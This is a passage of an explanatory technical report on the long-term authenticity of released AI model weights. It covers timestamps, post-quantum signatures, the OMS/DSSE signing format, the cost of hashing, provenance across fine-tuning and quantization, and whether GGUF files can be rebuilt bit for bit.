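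None of these mechanisms checks whether an entry is true. If the model refused 700 dangerous requests and Aldermoor signs a report that gives the number as 970, the log will still record the false report, and anyone can get proof that it was included. The only benefit is that Aldermoor can't replace the report later without being detected.

### Dates from a third party

A trusted timestamp, defined in RFC 3161 (2001), is an older way to get a date from someone other than the signer. The signer sends only a digest to a timestamp authority, so the authority never sees the content. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and sends it back. This reply, called a token, is a CMS SignedData container, so a recipient checks it and its certificate chain as described earlier.

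To date a signature, Aldermoor asks for a timestamp on the signature's own bytes and stores the token as an unsigned attribute. This shows that the signature existed by that time. It doesn't show that the signature was new, and Aldermoor could sign a report in January and get the timestamp in June. To rule that out, Aldermoor can first get a timestamp on the report and include that token among the signed attributes. The signature must then be later than the first token and earlier than the second:

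$$t_{\text{content}} \le t_{\text{signature}} \le t_{\text{timestamp}}.$$

A timestamp authority could lie about the time or collude with the signer. Using two unrelated authorities or adding a log entry makes this harder.

Timestamps also solve the problem of certificate expiry. If a token shows that Aldermoor signed in March 2026, the recipient can check the certificate as of that date instead of today. CAdES (CMS Advanced Electronic Signatures), a family of formats from the European standards body ETSI, builds on this idea in four levels.

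| CAdES level | What the envelope contains | What it withstands |
|---|---|---|
| B-B | Signature and signed attributes, including the certificate's digest | Someone swapping the certificate |
| B-T | The above and a timestamp on the signature | Later expiry or revocation of the signer's certificate |
| B-LT | The above and all the certificates and revocation data needed to check it | Authorities closing or deleting old records |
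| B-LTA | The above and a timestamp over the whole collection, renewed as needed | Expiry of the timestamp authority's certificate, and ageing algorithms |

The highest level relies on repeated timestamping. Suppose an archive adds a new timestamp in 2036, using a stronger algorithm than the one from 2026. A recipient in 2045 checks the 2036 token first. It shows that the 2026 token already existed in 2036, when nobody could yet forge tokens made with the older algorithm, so the 2026 token is genuine. The 2026 token then shows that Aldermoor signed while its certificate was valid. If the archive waits until someone has broken the older algorithm, a new timestamp can't show that the 2026 token is genuine, because someone could have forged that token shortly before the new timestamp was added.

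### When algorithms age

RSA, the oldest widely used signature scheme, depends on the difficulty of factoring, or finding two large prime numbers when only their product is public. The RSA challenge numbers were published to test this difficulty, and from 2020 the largest one factored had 829 bits. In September 2026, two larger ones were factored 16 days apart. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, which *New RSA number factored* equates to about 74 bits of security, meaning that an attacker needs roughly $2^{74}$ steps. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, then published the two factors of an 896-bit number, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis used idle graphics processors and an established mathematical method, with existing software that AI agents had adapted to run on those processors.

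The cost of that method, the number field sieve, grows roughly as

$$\exp\!\left(1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln \ln N)^{2/3}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number to factor. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks attacks on RSA, estimates from this that a 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit record. For a 1024-bit key, the same formula gives a factor of only about 30, so an attacker with roughly 30 times the computing that Weis used could probably break one. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports two further advances from November, one that cuts the cost of forging 1024-bit signatures and one that makes factoring such keys cheaper. Keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure.

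US federal agencies had to stop making 1024-bit RSA signatures at the end of 2013, so new releases should not be affected, but signatures made before then still exist. Anyone who can factor the key behind a 1024-bit signature from 2010 can use that key to sign a different file today, and only a trusted timestamp or log entry would distinguish the original.

Elliptic-curve signatures, which use much shorter keys, may be at risk sooner. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 5 December that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the schemes. They said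 the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA's list of algorithms to look for implicitly includes P-256, the most common curve, and explicitly includes Ed25519's family, but omits RSA. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred the larger P-384 curve and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits. On 3 December, the day after the NSA's advisory, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 the browser would stop trusting certificate authorities with P-256 keys. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, notes that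 Google didn't explain why it had singled out that curve. Garrett sees reason to think P-256 is now weaker than 2048-bit RSA, because Chrome will still accept intermediates with 2048-bit RSA keys. Together, this is good evidence that P-256 has a problem, though no outsider has published what resources an attack would require.

Chrome's rule covers websites, not signed files, but Sigstore's Python software, which the model-signing tool runs on, has generated P-256 keys by default. Anyone can read the public half of each key in the log. An attacker who could break P-256 could therefore recover the private key that Aldermoor's pipeline used for ten minutes and then deleted, and sign any weights with it. Verifiers should still reject the file, because the attacker couldn't get a log entry or timestamp dated within those ten minutes without also forging the signature of the log or the timestamp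 authority. Even then, the Merkle tree would remain secure because it uses only a hash function, but people would need an old root to check it against, from a source they trusted for some reason other than the root's signature.

### Post-quantum signatures

NIST published two general-purpose post-quantum signature standards in August 2024. The security of ML-DSA depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, while that of SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions. CMS can carry both kinds of signature, under rules the IETF published for SLH-DSA in July 2025 (RFC 9814) and for ML-DSA that October (RFC 9882). Software and certificate authorities are further behind in supporting them, and Valsorda, who is working on that support, thinks many organisations will need RSA or P-384 as a stopgap.

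| Scheme | Hard problem | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with P-256 | Elliptic curves | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| RSA-3072 | Factoring | 384 bytes | 384 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | Lattices | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-256s | Hash functions | 64 bytes | 29,792 bytes |

NIST is also considering additional schemes, partly to find shorter signatures. HAWK was one of the nine candidates in the third round and the only one that uses lattices, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that its Mythos Preview model had found a much faster attack on HAWK. Recovering a HAWK private key means finding a hidden transformation between two lattices. Van Gent and Pulles had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would reduce this to a problem of about half the size, but nobody knew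 whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. Mythos found one in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a target, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million.

The versions of HAWK proposed for real use are still impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore their strength, but Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, observes that efficiency was HAWK's whole justification. He adds that nobody had deployed the scheme and that the attack doesn't carry over to its relative Falcon, which NIST is standardising. He is troubled that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The tools were well known, but nobody had combined them during HAWK's two rounds of expert review over two years. A signature that has to last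 for decades shouldn't depend on a scheme that young.

ML-DSA has had more scrutiny, including from the same company. In November Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm for attacking the kind of structured lattice that ML-DSA uses. A panel of cryptographers concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm doesn't threaten ML-DSA in practice. Breaking even the smallest version this way would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. Older attacks need much less computation but are still infeasible. The panel expects the algorithm to improve, so it advises choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes that depend on different mathematics, and designing systems so that a broken scheme is easy to replace.

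### Signing weights that may circulate for decades

This advice is easy to follow for a release like Aldermoor's, because a 30 KB signature is negligible next to 800 GB of weights, though it would be a burden on every chat answer. Aldermoor can sign its manifest with both ML-DSA-87 and SLH-DSA and put the two signatures in one CMS container. It also has to require recipients to check both, since by default one valid signature is enough. An attacker would then have to break both the lattice-based scheme and the hash-based one.

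Garrett notes that most security chips more than a couple of years old support only 2048-bit RSA and P-256, so Aldermoor may need new equipment to keep a post-quantum key off ordinary disks. It could use the key only for this release and then destroy it, as Sigstore does.

The digests in the manifest need as much care as the signatures, because an attacker who can find a second file with the same digest doesn't need to forge a signature. SHA-256 is sound today. Listing a second digest for each file, computed with a differently designed hash function such as SHA3-512, would add about 10 KB and give later users a fallback if SHA-256 is broken.

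On release day, Aldermoor should get timestamps from two authorities, preferably ones that already sign with post-quantum keys, and record the signatures in a public log. It should store the timestamp tokens, the inclusion proof, the full certificate chains and the current revocation data beside the weights, so that nobody has to request them from a company that may no longer exist. For models it has already released with P-256 signatures, it should get post-quantum timestamps now, while a forged signature is still improbable.

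After that, somebody has to renew the timestamps every few years, before the algorithms behind them weaken. A library, a model-hosting site or a regulator could do this without Aldermoor's private keys. Renewal normally means hashing a few kilobytes, but if SHA-256 itself starts to fail, they will have to read all 800 GB of weights again and timestamp new digests before anyone learns to produce a different file with the same SHA-256 digest.

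## Signing the files of a released model

So far Aldermoor's manifest has listed only the 160 weight files, but the folder that users download also contains other files. A configuration file gives the number and size of the model's layers. A tokenizer converts text into the numbers the model works with, and a chat template marks where the user's words end and the model's begin. Many releases also include program code. Changing any of these can change what the model does without changing the weights. The malware on the counterfeit Privacy Filter page was in a script, so checking a signature over the weights alone would not have revealed it.

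Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why two older ways of signing suit models badly. One is to pack everything into a single file and sign that, as publishers of operating systems do. Changing one word of the configuration then means hashing and distributing the whole package again. Aldermoor also couldn't put its model on Hugging Face as a single file, because the site limits files to 50 GB and recommends pieces of about 20 GB. The other way is to sign each file separately, as some Linux distributions do with their packages, but this allows the file swapping described earlier for CMS.

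A hash function can process a file as a stream, so checking one signature over a whole model doesn't require loading all of it into memory, although Red Hat also says it does. A better objection to a single signature is that a user who needs only one component has to fetch and hash all the others.

### From a folder to a signature file

The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format uses a signed manifest instead. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published it in June 2025, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe its parts. The reference implementation is the model-signing tool whose Sigstore method appeared in the previous section. It works as follows:

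1. The tool hashes every file in the folder, apart from any that the signer tells it to ignore. It can also divide large files into shards and hash each shard separately.
2. It lists the path and digest of each file or shard in a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a common format for claims about software.
4. It labels the statement with its type and signs the label and statement together, following the rules of the Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE).
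5. It places the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, along with the material a recipient needs to check the signature, and saves the bundle as a small file next to the model.

The result has three layers:

```
model.sig  (Sigstore bundle)
  verification material    public key or certificates; log entry if there is one
  DSSE envelope
    payload type           "this is an in-toto statement"
    payload
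      subjects             file paths and digests
      predicate type       "this is a model signature, version 1.0"
      predicate            further claims about the files
    signature
```

The signature is detached from the weights, which stay where they are, but the bundle contains the manifest. The CMS envelope sketched earlier for Aldermoor is arranged the same way.

The middle layer comes from in-toto, a framework for recording the steps in producing software. An ordinary signature covers a file or its digest, and the recipient has to work out what the signer meant by it. *Software attestations*, part of the SLSA rules for secure software production, describes a more general form, a signed statement that identifies some files and makes a claim about them, called the predicate. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the GitHub user ralphbean points out that the same wrapper,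 with a different predicate, could hold a record of how a model was built or an inventory of its datasets and parent models.

OMS therefore has an obvious place to record the parent model and training run, which had no field in CMS, but that place is still mostly empty. Maruseac and colleagues list an optional section for annotations but mark it as "future support coming". Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the reference tool, likewise describes signed model-card information as a future feature. For now, an OMS signature supports claims about integrity and origin, but not about process.

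To verify a model, the tool first checks the signature, then hashes the files on disk and compares the result with the signed manifest. Red Hat tried this on a copy of IBM's granite-3.2-2b-instruct. With the configuration file deleted, the tool reported "Signature mismatch", even though the signature was valid and only the folder had changed.

If Aldermoor corrects its chat template, it needs a new manifest and a new signature. The format lets it reuse the we
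digests it kept from last time instead of hashing the weights again. If someone has tampered with a weight file since then, downloaders will detect the change because the new manifest still lists the original file's digest.

### How DSSE fixes the type of the content

A DSSE signature covers a string built by a rule called pre-authentication encoding (PAE). For a type $t$ and content $b$, *DSSE Protocol* (2024) defines it as

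```
PAE(t, b) = "DSSEv1" + " " + len(t) + " " + t + " " + len(b) + " " + b
```

where `len` gives a length in bytes, written as a decimal number. The signer then computes

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}},\, H(\mathrm{PAE}(t, b))).$$

The lengths matter because a signer who merely joined the type to the content would leave the boundary between them open. The type `model` with the content `-card: safe` would give the same bytes as the type `model-card` with the content `: safe`, so an attacker could move the boundary and keep the signature. Under PAE the two strings differ:

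```
DSSEv1 5 model 11 -card: safe
DSSEv1 10 model-card 6 : safe
```

Strenzke's attack on CMS relied on the signed attributes being optional. In DSSE, every valid signature covers a string that starts with the same marker and a type, so nobody can remove the type and present the rest as something else. The reverse attack is still possible if Aldermoor signs customers' uploads as raw files with its release key, because a customer could upload a complete PAE string and get back a valid DSSE signature on a statement of their choosing.

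The type also has to be specific. *DSSE Protocol* advises against general labels such as "JSON", because two programs that read JSON can interpret the same text differently. In OMS, however, the DSSE label identifies the content only as an in-toto statement, so a program also has to check the predicate type inside to learn which kind it is. If a program skipped that check and Aldermoor's safety team signed a statement listing the same 160 files as having failed a test, the program might accept it as a release signature.

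DSSE also lets a recipient verify the signed data before interpreting it. A DSSE envelope carries the exact bytes that the signer signed, whereas to check CMS signed attributes, a recipient has to parse the container and encode the attributes in DER. Verifying first means that less code handles data that an attacker may have written. The *Proposal of TAP-17 & Updates to POUF-1* gave verification before interpretation as its first reason for recommending DSSE for The Update Framework, a system for securing software updates. After verification, the program must use the same bytes it verified, because reading the envelope again might return different data.

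### OMS beside CMS

| Part | CMS | OMS |
|---|---|---|
| Content digest | One digest in a signed attribute; many files need a manifest | A digest for each file or shard, inside the signed statement |
| Content type | Signed if the signer includes attributes | Always signed, with a second type inside the statement |
| Further claims | Signed attributes, each with a registered number | Predicate fields, written as JSON text |
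| Signer's identity | Certificate outside the signature, which a signed attribute can bind to it | Certificate or key outside the signature |
| Time | Signer's claimed time; third-party timestamp as an unsigned attribute | Time of the log entry, when the signer uses Sigstore |

The last row matters for publishers that don't use Sigstore's log. According to Red Hat, a bundle made with an ordinary key or certificate contains only the public key or certificate chain as verification material. The bundle doesn't show when it was signed, so expired certificates are again a problem. A publisher that signs this way should get a timestamp and store it beside the bundle.

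CMS would handle most of this equally well. Aldermoor could put the same manifest in a CMS envelope under its own content type, which would reveal a change to any file just as reliably. CMS is better in one respect for a long-lived release, as it already has rules for ML-DSA and SLH-DSA signatures. DSSE allows any signature scheme, but the documentation for version 1.1.1 of the OMS tool mentions only elliptic-curve keys for signers who supply their own. Its worked example generates a P-256 key. Given the doubts about that curve, an Aldermoor engineer following the example today would do better to use P-384, which the tool also accepts.

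DSSE is clearer than CMS about multiple signers. The recipient picks a number $t$ and a list of $n$ trusted keys, and accepts the envelope only if at least $t$ different keys on the list have signed it. If a report needs two signatures, deleting the auditor's would make verification fail. In CMS, each application has to define this rule itself.

Maruseac and colleagues say OMS uses the bundle for compatibility with existing Sigstore tools, and Red Hat says that DSSE keeps the manifest and signature in one file. Neither explains why OMS didn't use CMS, which can also keep them in one file. The fullest comparison is in a draft for the second version of Notary, a related project that signs container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run). The draft compares CMS with DSSE and two formats used for web tokens. It lists as advantages that CMS is mature and widely used, and that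 third-party timestamps already come in that format. It lists as drawbacks that Go, the project's programming language, had no stable CMS library, and that CMS is closely tied to certificates, which makes bare keys awkward to use.

Notary didn't recommend DSSE either. It chose one of the web-token formats, objecting that DSSE had few users, no published internet standard, no field for certificates and no settled place for timestamps. In OMS, the Sigstore bundle supplies the certificates and log proofs that DSSE leaves out.

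Some engineers dislike CMS. In a discussion of SSH signatures on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), one participant complained that ASN.1, the notation in which CMS is written, encourages very complex formats and that "CMS makes things even worse". The thread also included a defence of CMS's timestamps as critical for signed Windows programs, and a warning that signature formats tend to acquire features until they become copies of PGP or CMS. OMS has partly followed this pattern. It needs three nested layers to hold roughly what a CMS container holds in one, although each layer is text that developers can read with everyday tools.

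### Hashing 800 GB

Signing itself takes milliseconds, so nearly all the work is hashing. The time is the size of the model divided by the throughput:

$$\text{time} = \frac{800\ \text{GB}}{\text{throughput}}.$$

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that an ordinary processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each with SHA-256. At that rate, 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, Aldermoor's 800 GB would take between 5 and 10 minutes. The paper also says that a single 100 GB model can take "several minutes", which is much slower than its own estimate implies. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing an 8.6 GB model takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At the slowest speed, Aldermoor's files would take 40 minutes.

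The 160 files are independent of each other, so a processor with many cores can hash several at once until the disk's read speed becomes the limit. A drive that reads 5 GB per second needs 160 seconds to deliver 800 GB. This is a small burden for the downloader, since the download alone takes an hour and three quarters over a connection of one gigabit per second.

The signature file is tiny by comparison. An entry with a 32-character file name and a SHA-256 digest takes about 130 bytes as JSON, so 160 weight files and ten others need about 22 KB. The bundle's encoding adds a third, which brings this to about 30 KB. A P-384 signature adds 96 bytes, and certificates and a log proof add a few kilobytes. If Aldermoor hashed its files in 1 GB shards, the tool's default size, the manifest would have 800 entries and the bundle would be perhaps 150 KB.

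### Hashing on the graphics processor

Ten minutes is acceptable for a single check, but an operator may want to check a model every time a server loads it. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models, which suggests that a model could change on a company's own disks after it has been verified. If the main processor hashes the files and then copies the weights to a graphics processor (GPU), an attacker with access to the machine could also alter them in between.

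Sentry hashes the weights after they reach GPU memory. It divides them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, gives each block to a separate thread, and combines the digests in a Merkle tree, the structure that transparency logs use. Gan and Ghodsi tested five models, from a 270 MB image classifier to GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that takes up 8.6 GB. For comparison they hashed the same models in the usual Sigstore way on a 64-core AMD Threadripper processor. These are results for the fastest version of Sentry:

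| Hash function | GPU | Model | Speed-up over the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | RTX A6000 | GPT2, 1.1 GB | 11 times |
| SHA-256 | A100 | GPT2-XL, 8.6 GB | 52 times |
| SHA-3 | RTX A6000 | GPT2-XL, 8.6 GB | 269 times |

The figure of 269 depends heavily on the choice of hash function. Modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256, which make the baseline faster and the speed-up smaller. The comparison also favours the GPU because the ordinary method hashes the model sequentially, which leaves most of the 64 cores idle. Hashing shards in parallel on those cores would narrow the gap.

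Even so, the result is useful for a company in Aldermoor's position. Its weights are too large for any one GPU in the study, so it would split them across many GPUs, each of which could hash its own share. Loading would then take longer than checking. Spoczynski and Melara give a speed of 32 GB per second for PCIe 5.0, the usual link between a computer's main memory and its GPU. At that rate, 800 GB would take 25 seconds to cross a single link.

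Sentry can't check an existing OMS manifest of whole files, because the manifest lists SHA-256 file digests and Sentry computes Merkle roots. The signer has to use Sentry's method too. Sentry's model check covers only the weights as loaded, so the tokenizer, configuration and code need a separate check. Sentry can also record a digest for every layer. This would show which layers a later version changed, but it makes the signed payload larger. For an image model with 932 layers, the payload grew from 558 bytes to 294,732.

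Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose a similar system for Intel's GPUs. They say it cuts the time to check 100 GB "from minutes to seconds", but give no timings. They also claim a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would require hashing more than a terabyte per second, about thirty times what a single PCIe link can deliver by their own figure. Their plan for hardware attestation of the check depends on an Intel feature that they describe as still to come. Until someone publishes measurements of the Intel system, only Sentry has evidence to support it.

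### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has gone furthest among publishers, using OMS for its NGC catalogue. The company announced that it signs every model it publishes there, but an NVIDIA white paper on its development process says only that signing has started and that complete coverage is an "eventual goal". NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* illustrates the catalogue's "Signed" badge with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature is NVIDIA's, so it shows that NVIDIA published those files but doesn't show that Meta made them.

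NIM, NVIDIA's software for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with known checksums, but users must check signatures themselves. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells them to find the model's profile number, look up the matching version in a file inside the software package, download the model, its signature and a certificate, and then run the OMS tool. This procedure checks the new download, not the files a running server has already loaded. The certificate also comes from the same NGC service as the model, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace both. A careful user would save an early copy of the certificate and compare later copies with it.

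IBM signs every checkpoint of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer, which helped develop OMS, described Google as still prototyping in 2025. The extent of signing among developers of the most popular open-weight models is less clear, and NVIDIA's signature on a copy of Llama is not evidence that Meta signs its own releases.

Model-hosting sites could make signing much more common. OpenSSF wants them to sign each model when a user uploads it, verify signatures automatically and display a "signed" status that "confirms the model's authenticity". That last phrase overstates what the signature proves. Access controls would stop the account Open-OSS from signing as OpenAI, but its counterfeit would still get the "signed" status under its own name. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) also observe in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on today's hosting sites shows whether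 an uploaded model matches the one that came out of training. A site's signature can't show this either because it is made at upload, so the developer has to sign during training.

Checking signatures at deployment would protect users who never check them themselves. Many companies run their models on Kubernetes, which manages programs across groups of machines. An operator can install an admission controller that inspects each program before it starts, and this controller could refuse any model without a valid signature from an approved publisher. In April 2025, Red Hat presented this as an idea for the future. A year later, Red Hat's package of the OMS tool was still labeled "Tech Preview" on PyPI (2026), the main index of Python software.

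Few people seem to run the tool. DepScope, a site that tracks software packages, put its downloads at 1,584 a week in April 2026. That somewhat undercounts its use, since one download can serve a whole company and the tool also comes in other packages. But the figure is very small compared with the traffic of a popular model, and automated test systems probably account for some of the downloads.

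### If nobody checks, or unsigned copies are welcome

A signature prevents nothing unless someone checks it, but it can still help after an incident. A downloader who suspects that her copy caused the incident can use the signed manifest to find out whether her files differ from Aldermoor's, and which ones do. If an attacker replaced the files on the main download page, the first user to verify them could warn the others. Other users' checks won't reveal a targeted attack, in which a mirror site sends altered files to a single company and genuine ones to everybody else, so that company has to verify its own copy.

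Automated checks can fail too. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, a bug in the first stable release of the OMS tool made its command-line version add a message that verification had passed, and exit with the success code, even when verification had failed. A pipeline that relied on that exit code would have accepted every altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. Operators can guard against such faults by occasionally running the checker on a model they have deliberately damaged.

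An option added in version 1.1.0 needs similar care. It lets users tell the tool to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. This is convenient when a program leaves notes or temporary files there, but it also means that someone could add a malicious script to Aldermoor's folder without causing an error. If the software that loads the model runs scripts it finds there, it could run the malicious one even though the signature is valid.

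Accepting unsigned copies undermines signing more thoroughly. An attacker who can't forge Aldermoor's signature can delete it, and software that treats a missing signature as normal will load the altered model. The downloader is protected only if she knows that Aldermoor signs all its releases and if her software rejects unsigned copies. NVIDIA's progress towards signing all its models matters because, while some genuine models are unsigned, a user who finds no signature can't tell an attack from an omission, and she will soon get used to clicking past the warning. Aldermoor should announce a date after which it will sign every release, using a channel separate from the download page, and keep to it.

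Google recommends verifying the signature at every handover: when a model reaches a hosting site, when someone deploys it, and when another team trains it further. The signature's guarantee depends on the training machines being trustworthy, because weights sabotaged during training still pass verification if they are signed afterwards. It also depends on people running the files that Aldermoor signed, but Liu and Tsai point out that many run quantized copies made by somebody else.

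## Linking signatures across training, fine-tuning and quantization

A signature covers exact bytes, and almost everything people do to a model changes those bytes. Training turns a dataset into a checkpoint. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, turns the checkpoint into a specialised model. Quantization then shrinks the model to fit on cheaper hardware. Each step produces files with new digests, so Aldermoor's signature no longer matches them, even if everyone involved was honest.

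Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes Aldermoor's model on clinical notes and publishes the result, and a volunteer then publishes a 4-bit copy of it. To trace that copy back to Aldermoor, the downloader needs a provenance statement for each step, in which whoever carried out the step signs the digests of its inputs and outputs.

```
training documents (d1)
        |
        |   statement 1, signed by Aldermoor:      d1 -> d2
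        v
checkpoint, 800 GB (d2)      clinical notes (d3)
        |                           |
        +-------------+-------------+
                      |   statement 2, signed by the hospital:   d2, d3 -> d4
                      v
        fine-tuned model, 800 GB (d4)
                      |
                      |   statement 3, signed by the volunteer:  d4 -> d5
                      v
        4-bit copy, a little over 200 GB (d5)
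```

She works backwards from her own file, which hashes to d5. Statement 3 lists d5 as its output and d4 as its input. Statement 2 links d4 back to d2, which she can compare with the digest in Aldermoor's signed release.

If everything matches, she knows the statements are consistent with each other, but not that they are true. The volunteer could name d4 as his input and still publish a file with a hidden flaw, so someone has to repeat the step to check his work.

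Real chains can be longer. Spoczynski and Melara list dataset providers, the original developer, fine-tuners, companies that optimise models for particular hardware, and operators, each of whom would have to sign separately. Some of these parties don't change the original weights. For example, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, adds a small set of numbers called an adapter, often in a separate file. A statement about such a model has to name both files, because the adapter is useless without the model it was trained for.

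### How many quantized models can an outsider rebuild?

Repeating Aldermoor's training run would be very expensive and probably wouldn't produce the same bytes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model's answers can change with the number and version of the GPUs it runs on. That finding is about running models, but training involves the same kind of arithmetic for much longer. Quantization is a better candidate for repeating because an ordinary processor can do it.

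Software distributors already check their work by rebuilding it. Debian, a version of Linux, builds each of its packages twice under different conditions, and over 96% come out the same bit for bit. Liu and Tsai asked how many quantized models would allow a similar check. They studied GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. A GGUF file $Q$ is the output of a transformation $T$ with five inputs:

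$$Q = T(W, \theta, C, M;\ E).$$

Here $W$ is the full-precision weights, $\theta$ is the recipe (how many bits each part of the model gets) and $C$ is a calibration matrix, explained below. $M$ is the tokenizer, chat template and metadata. $E$ is the environment, which includes the version of the quantizing program, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the settings for arithmetic. Their measure, the Independent Verifiability Rate (IVR), is the share of files that an outsider can rebuild exactly:

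$$\mathrm{IVR} = \frac{\text{files that an outsider can rebuild bit for bit}}{\text{files examined}}.$$

An August 2026 survey covered the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, and the survey examined one file header from each of the remaining 198, which came from 61 publishers. A repository passed only if its publisher made the source weights and any calibration matrix available and recorded both the quantizer's version and the environment. None of the 198 passed.

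The figure of zero measures what publishers write down, so it understates how many files can be rebuilt. GGUF has no field for the environment, so no header could have passed. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for each model. Nineteen cards named the llama.cpp release and one gave some of the build settings, but none named the compiler or processor type used to make the quantized file. For 148 of the 198 models, the missing record of version and environment was the only obstacle. That count is generous because it treats the parent's weights as the source for a fine-tuned model. At least three of the 198 files can be rebuilt by guessing the environment.

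### Two settings missing from the model cards

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from four repositories by bartowski, a publisher who discloses more than most, including the full-precision weights, the calibration matrix and the llama.cpp release. Each repository had a 4-bit and an 8-bit file, which made eight targets. Using only the information on the cards, they rebuilt one. Adding two more settings let them rebuild seven on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs and servers, and five on arm64, the type in recent Macs.

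The table shows how many tensors (the arrays of weights that make up a model) match. The comparison excludes the metadata because llama.cpp writes a local file path there.

| File | Tensors | x86, card only | x86, both settings | arm64, both settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit | 335 | 260 | **335** | **335** |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 4-bit | 335 | 260 | **335** | **335** |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 441 | 341 | **441** | **441** |
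| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 339 | 170 | 170 at best | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8-bit | 335 | 299 | **335** | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 8-bit | 335 | 299 | **335** | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8-bit | 441 | 393 | **441** | **441** |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 339 | **339** | **339** | **339** |

One of the missing settings was the recipe, which sets how many bits each tensor gets. The cards give only the name of a standard preset, such as Q4_K_M, but bartowski had kept some tensors of the Qwen3.5 models at 32 bits and stored others at 5, 6 or 8. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild all 23 published versions of the smallest model. They could rebuild none from the preset's name alone, but all 23 with the recipe, which a rebuilder can read from the header of the finished file. A recipe taken from a suspect file is worth checking, because a malicious quantizer could choose one that damages the model, and every rebuild that followed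 it would still match.

The other setting was floating-point contraction, in which the compiler replaces a separate multiplication and addition with one fused instruction. Computers round arithmetic results to a fixed number of digits. To calculate $a \times b + c$, separate instructions round the product and then the sum, while the fused instruction rounds only once, at the end. The two methods can give different answers. With three significant digits, $1.23 \times 4.56 - 5.60$ becomes $5.61 - 5.60 = 0.01$ if the product is rounded first. The fused instruction keeps the full product, 5.6088, and gives 0.0088.

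Such differences rarely matter to a model's quality, but they can change a quantized file. In the formats that 154 of the 198 files use, the program divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight as a low-bit whole number, called a code. Each block has its own scale, and multiplying it by a code gives roughly the original weight. The program searches for the scale with the smallest error. If two scales are almost equally good, a rounding difference can change which one the program picks, and this may also change the codes in that block.

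Compilers for arm64 use the fused instruction by default, while basic x86 processors don't have it. Two honest people can therefore quantize the same weights with the same release of llama.cpp and get different files. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Liu and Tsai found that the two processors' output differed in three of four formats, but matched in all four with contraction turned off. Turning it off changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within the noise. A proposed change to llama.cpp would turn contraction off for everyone, but as of September 2026 the project had not accepted it.

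Two of the 8-bit files failed only on arm64, and each differed in a single tensor. Some blocks in that tensor were all zeros, and the two processors had stored different codes for them. The difference is harmless, but it changes the digest. The 4-bit file of the 7B model failed on both processors. The older llama.cpp release used for this file adapts the program to the machine that builds it, and none of the six configurations that Liu and Tsai tried reproduced the published file.

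### The calibration matrix

All these rebuilds used bartowski's own calibration matrix, also called an imatrix. To make one, the quantizer runs the full-precision model on sample text and records statistics on how much each weight matters. The search for scales then gives priority to preserving the important weights.

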